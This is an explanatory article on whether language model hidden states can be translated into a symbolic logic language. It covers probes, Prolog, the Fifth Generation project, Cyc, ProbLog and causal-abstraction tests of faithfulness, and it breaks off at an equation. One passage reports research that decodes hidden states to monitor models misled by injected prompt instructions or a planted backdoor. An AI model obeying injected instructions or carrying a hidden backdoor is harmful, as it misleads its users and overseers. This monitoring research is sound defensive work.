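# Can the embedding spaces of language models be translated into a symbolic language that programs can use?

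## What is being proposed, and what does it assume?

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. It takes in words and puts out words, but in between it works on vectors, which are long lists of numbers. These numbers encode whatever the model has learned about cats or Paris and whatever it has gathered from the current sentence. People cannot easily decode the numbers, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

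One proposal is to translate the vectors into a compact formal language, like those logicians and programmers use, and let ordinary programs work on the translation. A program could look up what the model has encoded about cats, combine it with other facts by fixed rules, and get the same answer every time. By contrast, a language model on its own uses stochastic inference, which means it computes a probability for every possible next word and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities.

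The idea of a symbolic middle layer is older than today's models. Kim's *Large Language Models & Symbolic Structures* describes language processing from 1980 to 2013 as a pipeline in which software first turned text into a symbolic structure, and an application such as machine translation then worked from that structure. After 2013, neural networks that learned each task end to end replaced these pipelines. Kim writes that the older translation systems had explicit rules that people could inspect and control, but that errors passed down the pipeline and the systems' assumptions were too strong. The newer proposal would bring back the middle layer but take its symbols from the vectors of a network that has already learned the language.

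### From tokens to hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are usually words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A lookup table gives each token a vector called its input embedding, which is always the same for the same token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, released in 2020), and each layer produces a new vector, called a hidden state, for each token. For the input "Dogs jump." every layer produces three hidden states, including one for the full stop. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) examines seven open models whose hidden states contain from 1,600 to 5,376 numbers each. A model's embedding space is the space of all its input embeddings and hidden states.

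*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the passage through the layers as a running sum, called the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from one token's vector to another's, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token's vector separately. Both parts read from the stream and add their results back to it. The hidden state at any depth is therefore the input embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and information stays in the sum until a later layer subtracts it. A final step, the unembedding, turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities.

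The input embeddings alone would give a translator little information. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. At most, it can learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The embedding of "cats" is the same in "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so information about who chases whom can only come from the layers. In most current models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The full stop is therefore the first position where information about the whole sentence is available, which is why McCoy and colleagues looked there.

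The design of the network gives no reason to expect that a single number in the vector, such as the 217th, stands for a concept such as cats. As Elhage and colleagues point out, someone could rotate the whole space, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour, even though every number in every hidden state would change. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space that correspond to concepts. Their usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each concept has its own vector and that a hidden state is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, if the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then the vector for "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5). Some methods weight each vector in the sum, for instance by how strongly the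 concept is present.

Adding word vectors ignores word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same vector. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and any translation meant to be more than a word list has to overcome it.

### The middle language of a compiler

An intermediate representation is a precisely defined language that stands between a source and the programs that use it. The term comes from compilers, which turn the code people write into instructions for a particular chip. *LLVM*, Lattner's chapter on the compiler toolkit of that name, describes the usual design. A front end checks the source code and converts it into the shared language, an optimizer improves the converted code, and a back end turns the result into machine instructions. Supporting m source languages on n kinds of machine would take m × n separate compilers without a shared language,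 but takes only m front ends and n back ends with one. For six languages and five machines, that is 11 translators instead of 30.

Lattner stresses that LLVM's intermediate representation is a language in its own right, with well-defined semantics. An optimizer can replace the integer expression X − X with 0 without knowing whether the code was written in C or Haskell. The representation is also complete, so someone writing a front end needs to know nothing beyond it. In GCC, an older compiler, a late stage still uses the source-level form of the program to write debugging information. If a translation of hidden states were complete in this sense, the downstream program would never need to go back to the vectors.

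The proposal has language models in place of the source languages, and databases, theorem provers or monitoring tools in place of the machines. Six models and five tools would need 11 translators if one formal language could serve them all.

This comparison with compilers makes the proposal look easier than it is. Engineers can check a C front end against the language's written definition, but no such definition exists for GPT-3's hidden states, so someone has to discover what they mean. Elhage and colleagues liken this work to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code, which is the opposite of what a compiler does. A shared language also suits some sources better than others. Lattner gives the example of the Java virtual machine, whose bytecode imposes a particular object model and automatic memory management on every language that uses it, so C performs poorly there.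 A language of true-or-false facts might suit embedding vectors just as badly, because their values vary by degree.

### Four steps, with one sentence as the example

The proposal comes down to this procedure:

1. Read a hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
2. Write it as an expression in a formal language with a defined syntax (which expressions are allowed) and a defined meaning for each expression.
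3. Run a program or an inference engine on the expression.
4. If wanted, turn the result back into a vector and put it into the model.

The input "cats chase dogs." has four tokens, including the full stop. A model with forty layers produces 160 hidden states for it, and the reading step has to pick one or several. For example, it could pick the full stop's hidden state at layer 20.

The translation might then be chase(cats, dogs). This notation is only an illustration, and no model contains it. The relation comes first, followed by its two arguments in brackets, and by definition the first argument does the chasing. So chase(dogs, cats) has a different meaning, whereas the plain sum of the concept vectors is the same in both cases.

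*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) makes "meaning" exact by mapping each network state to a set of interpretations. An interpretation marks every basic statement of the language as true or false, and using sets allows for statements that the network does not represent. Suppose the language has only two statements, chase(cats, dogs) and sleep(cats). A hidden state that determines whether cats chase dogs but not whether they sleep corresponds to two interpretations, one in which cats sleep and one in which they don't. A state that determines neither corresponds to all four possible interpretations.

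Next comes the program. A logic program is a set of facts and if-then rules from which an engine derives answers to queries; Prolog is the best-known language for writing them. Let a programmer add the rule that Y flees X if X chases Y:

flee(Y, X) ← chase(X, Y)

T(M) is the set of statements that the rules yield in one pass from a set of statements M, with a fact counting as a rule that has no conditions. The engine starts with no statements and applies T repeatedly. The first pass gives chase(cats, dogs), the second adds flee(dogs, cats), and the third changes nothing. The engine has then reached a fixed point, where T(M) = M, and can stop. It gives the same answer, "dogs", every time it is asked who flees. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* notes that programs always reach such a fixed point if their rules contain no cycles, but may not otherwise.

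In the last step, a second translator turns flee(dogs, cats) into a vector and adds it to the hidden state at the full stop, so that it affects the model's next words. Roughly similar edits have worked. McCoy and colleagues gave a model the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and changed the position of "clever" inside the hidden state, and the model continued as if the lawyer were the clever one.

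Published systems cover different parts of this process. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) took the hidden states for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and decoded them into WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). A logic engine could use these expressions without further conversion.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in English and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The rebuilt vectors account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals, compared with zero for always guessing the average vector. The descriptions are far richer than a formula such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse), but they contain invented details,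 and English lacks the fixed semantics that an inference engine would need to derive anything from them.

Meijer's *Virtual Machinations* uses the formal language and the engine but not the hidden states. The model writes its reasoning as a mixture of ordinary prose and Prolog-like calls, which an outside program executes.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that a model's embedding space "can be translated" may mean its vocabulary, its states or its computation. Translating the vocabulary means finding, for each concept the model uses, a symbol that matches some pattern in its hidden states. Translating a state means writing everything the model represents at one moment, with its structure, as an expression such as chase(cats, dogs). Translating the computation means expressing in symbols how the model gets from one state to the next and finally to its answer. *Propositional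 Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between conceptual, propositional and algorithmic interpretability.

Translating the vocabulary correctly does not guarantee translating states correctly. In Chalmers's example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, which is compatible with both "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans". *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) provides a less dramatic example. It tests models on texts about objects in numbered boxes, using probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one fact off a hidden state. There is one probe for each of 100 possible objects. One text mentions nine objects, and by the end eight of them are in boxes and the jar is in none. Probes for mentions only have to report the nine objects, while probes for the final state have to put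 eight objects in the correct boxes and report the other 92, including the jar, as absent. A translator that had only the vocabulary could identify every mentioned object without detecting that the jar is no longer in a box.

Chalmers points out that a system can take a proposition to be true, aim to bring it about, or suppose it for the sake of argument, and that these attitudes lead to very different behaviour. The expression chase(cats, dogs) gives only the content, so an expression for a state would also need a label for the attitude.

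A correct translation of a state does not show what computation the model performs. In the example above, the rule about fleeing came from the programmer. The translation is enough for someone who wants to query the model's state like a database, but it does not explain why the model went on to write "the dogs ran". The model may contain no such rule, only a tendency for some words to follow others. McCoy and colleagues say that they describe the structure of hidden states without explaining how the network produces it, and compare themselves to a biologist who describes a finished feather without studying how it grows. Elhage and colleagues did study the computation, but they restricted their 2021 work to models with at most two layers and no MLPs.

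Much confusion about the proposal comes from evidence for the vocabulary that someone then quotes as evidence for the computation.

### Why people want it

One attraction of a symbolic language is that programs could query it exactly. Chalmers proposes "thought logging", a system that would use the computational facts about an AI system to list its beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. His short example log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A program could search such a log for every goal that mentions a given person. Exactness also matters when programs pass data to the model. Meijer describes a weather tool that returns 10,000°F for Palo Alto, which the model silently changes to 100°F because that is more plausible. He proposes giving the model only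 the names of variables and keeping their values in an outside engine.

Inspection is the use with the most direct evidence. Feng and colleagues tested three settings in which a model's output misrepresents its input: instructions injected into the prompt, a backdoor planted in the model, and gender bias. In all three, the propositions they decoded from the hidden states accurately described the input. If this result holds more widely, monitoring the decoded propositions would catch errors that monitoring the output would miss.

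Meijer suggests borrowing proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that its recipient can check by machine. Nobody can write such a proof about a list of 5,000 numbers with no stated meaning, but a formal expression can at least appear in a theorem. The theorem would be about the expression, so it would apply to the model only as far as the translation is faithful.

The last attraction is reuse. Fewer translators are needed, and Meijer points out that a user can also name a sequence of calls the model has already generated, add parameters, and give it back to the model as a new tool.

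### What has to be true for it to work

The proposal needs each symbol to stand for the same thing from one sentence to the next, and the evidence that concepts are this stable is mixed. Feng and colleagues trained their decoding method on simple English templates, and it still worked on short stories and Spanish translations. But Chalmers reviews experiments in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model would advise a visitor to fly to Rome, but it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. He also reports that "cheese" and "fromage" are handled quite separately. A symbol for the tower's location, or for cheese, would then be a simplification that holds for some prompts and fails for others.

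The translation also needs structure that can be recovered, so someone has to know where to find it. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes early probes for logical statements about small worlds, such as a set of beakers whose contents change over the course of a text. To find out what a beaker holds at the end, the probe reads the hidden states of the words that introduced that beaker at the start. The state of this world is therefore spread over many tokens, and the researchers had to work out which tokens belonged to which beaker. A translator may therefore need to gather information from throughout the text. The box experiments of 2026 read only the last token, and *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* uses separate probes to test whether the hidden state there holds the location of every object or only the contents of the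 box in question. If it holds only that box's contents, a translator that read the last token would get a different part of the world's state with each question.

Finally, the translation has to be short enough to use. Chalmers notes that a system which believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log would be infinite. He suggests logging only the judgements active at a given moment, logging only the most significant ones, or answering queries on demand. Some contents, such as map-like ones, may not fit well into any sentence and would need new notation. The tests so far avoid the length problem by using small worlds. The 2024 version of *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* describes its setting as a closed world with finitely many predicates and properties.

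A real model might still allow a short description if it kept the representations it uses for deliberate reasoning in one compact part of its embedding space. In July 2026, Anthropic reported something like this and called it the J-space. Once "France" is active there, the model can use it to get the country's capital, currency or continent, as one would want from a symbol. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model lost its higher-order abilities but still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts. Translating only the J-space would therefore give a shorter description, but it would leave out most of what the model does.

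## What did earlier reasoning systems built on logic programming achieve?

The proposal's third step, running an engine on formal expressions, has the longest history. The programming language Prolog, whose first version dates from 1972, grew out of Alain Colmerauer's aim to automate conversation between people and machines. According to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (Körner, Leuschel and colleagues, 2022), his previous system, a set of rewriting rules, translated Canadian weather reports from English into French for many years. Two much larger efforts followed, in which Japan built computers for logical inference and an American project called Cyc tried to write down common sense as logic. A translator of hidden states could use similar engines, but it would also run into some of the same problems.

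### How Prolog answers a question

A Prolog program consists of Horn clauses. A Horn clause has at most one conclusion, A, and any number of conditions, all of which have to hold:

A ← B₁ ∧ B₂ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ

A fact has a conclusion but no conditions, and a query has conditions but no conclusion. "Tom is in Paris or Rome" does not fit this form because it would need two alternative conclusions. Because the form allows at most one conclusion, the engine needs only a single rule of inference.

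The following program has three facts and one rule. In Prolog, ":-" stands for the arrow, a comma means "and", and a capital letter marks a variable.

```
parent(maria, paul).
parent(maria, tom).
parent(tom, lea).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

The query grandparent(maria, W) asks for Maria's grandchildren. To match it with the program, the engine uses unification, which means finding values for the variables that make two expressions identical. In an example from *NLProlog* (2019), country(Greece, Socrates) and country(X, Y) unify with X = Greece and Y = Socrates. The search for Maria's grandchildren goes like this:

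1. The query unifies with the rule's conclusion if X = maria and Z = W. The rule's conditions become the new goals: parent(maria, Y) and parent(Y, W).
2. The engine takes the leftmost goal and goes through the facts from the top. The first fact matches and gives Y = paul, which leaves the goal parent(paul, W).
3. No fact has Paul as a parent. The engine returns to its last choice and drops Y = paul.
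4. The second fact gives Y = tom, and the remaining goal is now parent(tom, W).
5. The third fact matches this goal with W = lea. No goals remain, so Lea is an answer.

This is backward chaining, in which the engine starts from the question and works back to the facts. The engine that derived flee(dogs, cats) worked forward from the facts and would have derived everything else that followed from them. The same rule also answers the opposite question, who Lea's grandparent is. The query grandparent(W, lea) returns Maria.

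Robert Kowalski published the procedure, called SLD-resolution, in 1974, building on a more general inference rule that Alan Robinson had introduced in 1965. SLD-resolution has two guarantees that nobody can give for a language model's answers: every answer it computes follows logically from the program, and it can reach every answer that follows. *FÆRDXEL* (2024), which describes an expert system for Danish traffic law, gives these guarantees for Datalog, a simple subset of Prolog.

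### Logic and control

A logic programming engine needs a set of clauses and a strategy for the order in which to try them. In 1979 Kowalski summed this up as "Algorithm = Logic + Control". The logic is the set of clauses, which determines what answers follow. The control is the strategy, which determines whether the engine finds those answers and how quickly.

Two definitions of "ancestor" with the same logic illustrate the difference. The first is:

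```
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Z).
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), ancestor(Y, Z).
```

The second changes only the order of the rules and of the conditions:

```
ancestor(X, Z) :- ancestor(Y, Z), parent(X, Y).
ancestor(X, Z) :- parent(X, Z).
```

With the first definition, the query ancestor(maria, W) returns Paul, Tom and Lea and then stops, but with the second it runs forever without returning anything. Prolog tries the top rule first and starts with its leftmost condition, so each goal about ancestors leads to another, endlessly. The answers still follow from the program, but Prolog's search order keeps it from reaching them. Some Prolog systems avoid such loops by keeping a table of goals and the answers found so far.

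### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build a new kind of computer based on logical inference. Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, passes on an account by Koichi Furukawa, who worked on the project. A logic programming language was to be the interface between the hardware and the software, like a compiler's intermediate representation. The planners wanted a thousand-processor prototype that would perform between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second. One inference is roughly one step in the search for Maria's grandchildren.

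The researchers began with Prolog but found that it could not describe processes that run at the same time, so they replaced it with KL1. In KL1, a process that has chosen a clause commits to it and cannot go back to try another. The project thus gave up part of what made Prolog a reasoning language in order to run on parallel machines. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, concedes that KL1 is not a pure logic language but considers it the best compromise available at the time.

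The project ended in March 1993. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. ICOT, the institute that ran the project, reported machines with 256 and 512 processors, and a theorem prover that ran 220 times faster on 256 processors. According to Bibel, the machines reached 100 million inferences per second, the lower end of the target. The researchers also wrote most of an operating system in KL1, about 133,000 lines of code, although many computer scientists had thought logic unsuitable for software that tracks changing states.

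Few people outside the project used any of this. Bibel put the project's economic impact at "probably close to zero", but argued that this was the wrong measure for basic research. Shapiro (1992) wrote that the applications had shown that the approach was practical, but had not shown its "conclusive superiority". He thought the people who needed the applications should have built them, and noted that the software ran only on the project's own machines. Neither evaluator was a neutral outsider. Bibel admitted that he had shared the project's vision from the start, and Shapiro's programming language had influenced KL1.

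The press was harsher. A *New York Times* story of June 1992, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the computer industry had moved in another direction. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that making Japanese industry more competitive was never the aim. These writers disagree mostly about how to judge the project and hardly at all about what the engineers built, which was a fast engine that still needed facts and rules to work on.

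### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc to supply the facts and rules, by writing down in logic what everybody knows and therefore nobody bothers to say. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and they cannot remember events that have not happened yet (Lenat, 1995). According to an essay by Yuxi Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), Lenat expected that once Cyc had enough of this knowledge, it would go on learning by reading texts and running its own experiments. By Liu's count, Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

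*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) shows how Cyc works out whether a person is smiling when they see their daughter take her first step. Cyc has general rules such as "People love their children" and "When something makes you happy, you smile". It assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this assumption with the rules. After about half a dozen steps it reaches a contradiction, so the assumption must be false. The list of steps also serves as an explanation of why the person is smiling.

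Cyc's language, CycL, can express far more than Horn clauses can, including what one person hopes that another believes, but this makes reasoning with it slow. Lenat's team therefore added special-purpose reasoners, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover would have to work through a long chain of "located in" statements, whereas a special-purpose reasoner stores all the consequences of such chains in advance and looks up the answer. The team kept the general prover as a last resort until they noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. Switching it off had no effect except that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

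Lenat and Marcus call it a trap to assume a single representation for knowledge. Cyc stated its knowledge in one language, but to reason at a useful speed it needed many redundant copies of that knowledge in other forms. This counts against the part of the compiler argument in which a single formal language serves every model and tool. A shared language for hidden states might likewise need a further translation for each kind of question.

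Cyc found some practical uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic on finding patients for clinical studies and giving the chain of reasoning behind each choice. But Lenat's prediction that Cyc would learn by reading did not come true. Liu, in *Cyc*, finds no evidence of general intelligence after forty years and says that secrecy at Lenat's company, Cycorp, made matters worse. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc had little influence on other research because it was a closed system. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment" but never managed to use it. The secrecy also makes Cyc hard to judge. For instance, the claim that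 it often produces hundred-step arguments within seconds comes from Lenat himself.

### What the defenders can point to

People who defend these systems argue that an engine's conclusions follow exactly from its premises, that the same program and query always give the same answer, and that anyone can check the steps. This defense does not depend on the systems having been intelligent. Cyc also records where each fact and rule came from. If an answer is wrong, an engineer can find and correct the assertion that caused it.

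In a project for the US National Library of Medicine, Cycorp and the Cleveland Clinic started from statistical correlations between mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. For each correlation, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it, from the mutation through a gene and a protein to the illness. One such chain led to early osteoporosis and implied that the patient would also have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D. The correlation alone did not imply this, and researchers could check it in the patient records.

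However, a conclusion reached by valid steps can still be uncertain. Nearly all of Cyc's rules hold only by default, so Lenat and Marcus speak of arguments rather than proofs. If an argument rests on ten independent premises that each hold in 95 per cent of cases, all ten hold together in only about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

Lenat and Marcus suggest that Cyc could help language models by checking their statements for errors, generating millions of common-sense statements as training data, or supplying the chain of reasoning for an answer. A language model could in turn translate English into CycL, so that Cyc would grow with less manual work. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain day, the result looked right at first, but it made the date the thing that touched the object. GPT-3 is now old, and having current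 models write logic programs is a serious alternative to decoding their vectors. In all of these suggestions, Cyc gets its knowledge from people or text, not from a model's hidden states.

In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus thinks researchers still have to get machines to represent common sense and reason about it, though he does not expect Cyc to replace language models.

### Which obstacles would a learned embedding space remove?

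**Entering knowledge by hand.** Cycorp's staff looked through texts for places where writers relied on their readers' common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the head belongs to the horse. If "head" becomes "roof", the roof belongs to the barn. To capture this, someone had to enter that animals have heads, that barns have roofs but no heads, and related facts, such as that two horses do not share a head. By Liu's figures an assertion cost less than seven dollars on average, so the expense came from the number of assertions. General rules reduced the number needed. A single rule about the biological classification replaced around a hundred million that Cyc would otherwise have needed to say that moose are not mice, that mice are not cats and so on for 10,000 kinds of living things.

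An embedding space could remove most of this work, because a language model has already learned from text what horses and barns have. The remaining task is to decode this knowledge and check whether it is true. Cycorp checked every assertion by hand and recorded its source. An assertion decoded from a hidden state has no source except the model, so even a perfect decoder would pass on the model's mistakes.

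Prolog is brittle because unification requires identical symbols. If the facts include country(greece, socrates) and the query is nation(X, socrates), Prolog finds no match. *NLProlog* replaces exact matching with weak unification, which lets two different symbols match if their learned vectors are similar enough. Neural theorem provers of this kind use vectors inside the logic engine and do not decode a language model. Weak unification can match "country" with "nation", but it can also match "married to" with "divorced from", because they occur in similar contexts. A rule about spouses could then be wrongly applied to divorced couples.

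Rules can also be brittle in borderline cases. Lenat's rule that people have to be awake to eat works well for ordinary meals, but not for a sleeping hospital patient with a feeding tube. The engine has to treat tube feeding as either eating or not eating, and it draws every consequence of that choice. A hidden state can represent tube feeding as partly like eating, but that partial resemblance is lost once a translator writes eats(patient). The translator then decides the borderline cases instead of the person who wrote the rule, and its decisions may be harder to notice.

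**The growth of search.** If ten clauses match at every step, there are 10⁸ possible chains of eight steps. A machine that performs 100 million inferences per second needs about a second to go through the last steps of these chains alone. A machine ten times faster gets one step further in the same time. So the Fifth Generation project's hardware could not have solved the search problem on its own. The numbers were far larger in Cyc. Lenat and Marcus write that a single step of reasoning from everything in it could produce tens of billions of new conclusions.

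In full predicate logic, which has variables and statements about "all" and "some", a search by resolution eventually finds a proof if one exists. If none exists, the search may run for ever, and no algorithm can tell in every case whether there is a proof. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing a weaker language, such as Datalog. A finite Datalog program has only finitely many possible conclusions, so an engine can always derive all of them and stop.

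Embeddings could help a good deal with control, because a network that has learned which rules tend to be useful could rank them for the engine to try. A bad ranking would slow the engine down but could not make it derive anything that does not follow from the program. The medical project gives some support for this approach. Statistics had already supplied both ends of each chain, and Lenat and Marcus report that explaining a given correlation was "exponentially faster" than having Cyc search for plausible chains without guidance. Even the best guidance would not remove the limit for full predicate logic.

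**Exceptions and missing facts.** Horn clauses cannot state that something is false. Prolog systems usually fill the gap with negation as failure: if the engine fails to prove a statement, it treats the statement as false. This works for a complete railway timetable, in which a train that is not listed does not run. It is dangerous in the following rule, where "\\+" is Prolog's sign for negation as failure:

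```
safe(P, penicillin) :- patient(P), \+ allergic(P, penicillin).
```

Under the rule, penicillin counts as safe for every patient with no recorded allergy to it. Once a nurse records an allergy, the program no longer draws that conclusion. Everyday reasoning needs to let new facts cancel earlier conclusions, which classical logic never allows. Keith Clark showed in 1978 that negation as failure is sound if one reads the program as a complete description, in which the listed allergies are the only ones.

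Cyc handles exceptions by collecting arguments for and against an answer and preferring the more specific ones. If Fred is a Spaniard, he probably speaks Spanish at home. If he also lives in Vitoria and most people there speak mainly Basque, Cyc prefers the argument for Basque. (The example is from Lenat and Marcus, who simply suppose this about Vitoria.)

Embeddings would make missing facts harder to handle. When a decoder finds no allergy in a hidden state, the patient may have no allergy, the text may not have mentioned one, or the model may represent the allergy in a form that the decoder misses. Negation as failure treats all three cases as "no allergy". A usable translation would therefore need separate expressions for "false" and "unknown", and some measure of how often the decoder misses facts.

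### Symbols and probabilities

How a system represents information, for example as symbols or as vectors, is a separate choice from how it draws conclusions, for example by strict deduction or by calculating with probabilities. Describing the proposal as replacing stochastic inference with logic mixes up these two choices.

ProbLog combines symbols with probabilities. De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen, in *ProbLog*, introduced it in 2007 as an extension of Prolog in which each clause has a probability of belonging to the program. A query's probability is the chance that it succeeds in a program drawn at random in this way. A tutorial by De Raedt has this example:

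```
0.8::stress(ann).
0.6::influences(ann, bob).
0.2::influences(bob, carl).
smokes(X) :- stress(X).
smokes(X) :- influences(Y, X), smokes(Y).
```

Each of the three facts may be true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 possible worlds. Ordinary Prolog rules apply within each world. Bob smokes if Ann is stressed and influences him. This happens in two worlds, one in which Bob influences Carl (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.096) and one in which he does not (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.384). The probability that Bob smokes is their sum, 0.48. Carl smokes only in the first of these worlds, so the probability that he smokes is 0.096.

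If we add a fourth fact, 0.5::influences(ann, carl), Carl can start smoking because of Ann directly, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or because of Bob, with probability 0.096. Adding the two gives 0.496, which is too high because it double-counts the worlds in which both happen. Those worlds have a total probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048, so the correct answer is 0.496 − 0.048 = 0.448.

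With 30 uncertain facts there would be more than a billion worlds, so solvers avoid listing them one by one. *Inference and learning in probabilistic logic programs using weighted Boolean formulas* (2013), for example, turns the program into a logical formula with weights attached. An exact solver of this kind returns 0.448 every time. A solver that instead draws a few thousand random worlds and counts those in which Carl smokes gives a slightly different number on each run, because of the sampling and not because of the language.

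Language models are also less random than the usual contrast suggests. In a forward pass, which takes the input through all the layers, the model multiplies and adds fixed numbers. The same input therefore gives the same hidden states and the same scores for the next token, apart from small rounding differences between machines or runs. Only the draw of the next token is random, and a user can avoid this by always taking the token with the highest score. The model's answers are then almost perfectly repeatable, but they may still be wrong in ways that nobody can trace. Logic adds a guarantee that the conclusions follow from the premises, and a list of the steps.

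ProbLog might also suit hidden states better than a language of plain true-or-false facts, since a decoder usually produces a score and not a yes or no. Such scores need care. In "The dog chased the cat because it was hungry", a decoder might give 0.7 to hungry(dog) and 0.3 to hungry(cat). ProbLog treats separate facts as independent, so it would conclude that both animals are hungry with probability 0.21 and that neither is with probability 0.21, although "it" refers to just one of them. The ProbLog manual describes a notation for this situation, the annotated disjunction, in which at most one of the alternatives is true:

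```
0.7::hungry(dog); 0.3::hungry(cat).
```

To write this line, the translator has to detect that the two scores belong to competing readings of one word. It also has to make sure that 0.7 is a real probability, meaning that about 70 per cent of the statements it scores at 0.7 are correct.

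## What would make a translation faithful?

A translation is faithful if it matches what the model represents and does, including the model's mistakes. If the model has taken "it" to mean the cat, then hungry(cat) is the faithful translation, even if the story's author meant the dog. One can check a score of 0.7 for hungry(dog) by reading the story to find out which animal was hungry, but this doesn't show whether the translation is faithful.

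No dictionary gives the meaning of a hidden state, so researchers have to judge a translation by what happens when they use it. The tests fall into four kinds, from weak to strong:

1. Reconstruction: the expression contains enough information to rebuild the hidden state.
2. Replacement: the model behaves as before when the rebuilt state takes the place of the original.
3. Intervention: changing a symbol in the expression has the same effect as changing the matching part of the hidden state.
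4. New cases: the match also holds for inputs and combinations that played no part in building the translation.

### Passing one test and failing the next

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers. The first lies anywhere between −10 and 10 and encodes the topic. The second is 0.5 if the sentence is negated and −0.5 if it isn't. A translation that records only the topic accounts for more than 99 per cent of the variance, but a model that continues from the rebuilt state can't distinguish "the dog barked" from "the dog didn't bark". So the share of variance that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recovered from English descriptions doesn't show how much of the information the model uses was preserved.

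A translator can also pass both reconstruction and replacement perfectly without translating anything, by writing out the vector in valid Prolog as number(1, 3.27), number(2, −0.5) and so on. The rebuilt state is exact, so the model behaves as before, but the Prolog makes it no easier for a program to find out whether the dog barked. A limit on the length of the description would rule this out.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a small network that illustrates the difference between replacement and intervention. The network adds three digits, i, j and k, using three hidden units. The first unit holds i + j, the second holds i + j + k, and the third holds k. The output copies the second unit. For the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden state is (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6.

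A translator might write partial(3) and last(3), and assign these symbols to the outer two units. A probe reads both numbers without error. The middle unit is their sum, 3 + 3, so the two symbols determine the whole state and the translation also passes replacement. If we change the partial sum to 9, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12 according to the translation. But when we set the first unit to 9 in the network, the output is still 6, because no later step reads that unit. The translation gives correct information about the input but assigns it to units that the network never uses.

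An experimenter who rebuilt the entire state from the changed expression would miss the fault, because the rebuilt state would be (9, 12, 3) and the output would be 12. A translation therefore has to specify which part of the hidden state carries each symbol, so that experimenters can test the symbols one at a time.

A translation that passes the intervention test can still fail on new cases. Suppose a network adds three digits, but its partial sum can't rise above 10. With small digits, the network matches the program in every experiment, including those that change the partial sum. For (7, 8, 1), however, the program gives 16 and the network gives 11, because it caps 7 + 8 at 10. In language, the most important new cases are new combinations of familiar words. A translator built from sentences such as "cats chase dogs" and "mice fear cats" should produce chase(mice, dogs) the first time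 it is given "mice chase dogs".

### Causal abstraction

The theory behind the intervention test is causal abstraction. It compares two routes from a changed network to a symbolic result. One can change the network, let it run and translate the outcome, or one can translate the change, make it in the program and let the program run. If the program is a faithful description of the network, both routes lead to the same place. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, express this as an equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

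τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

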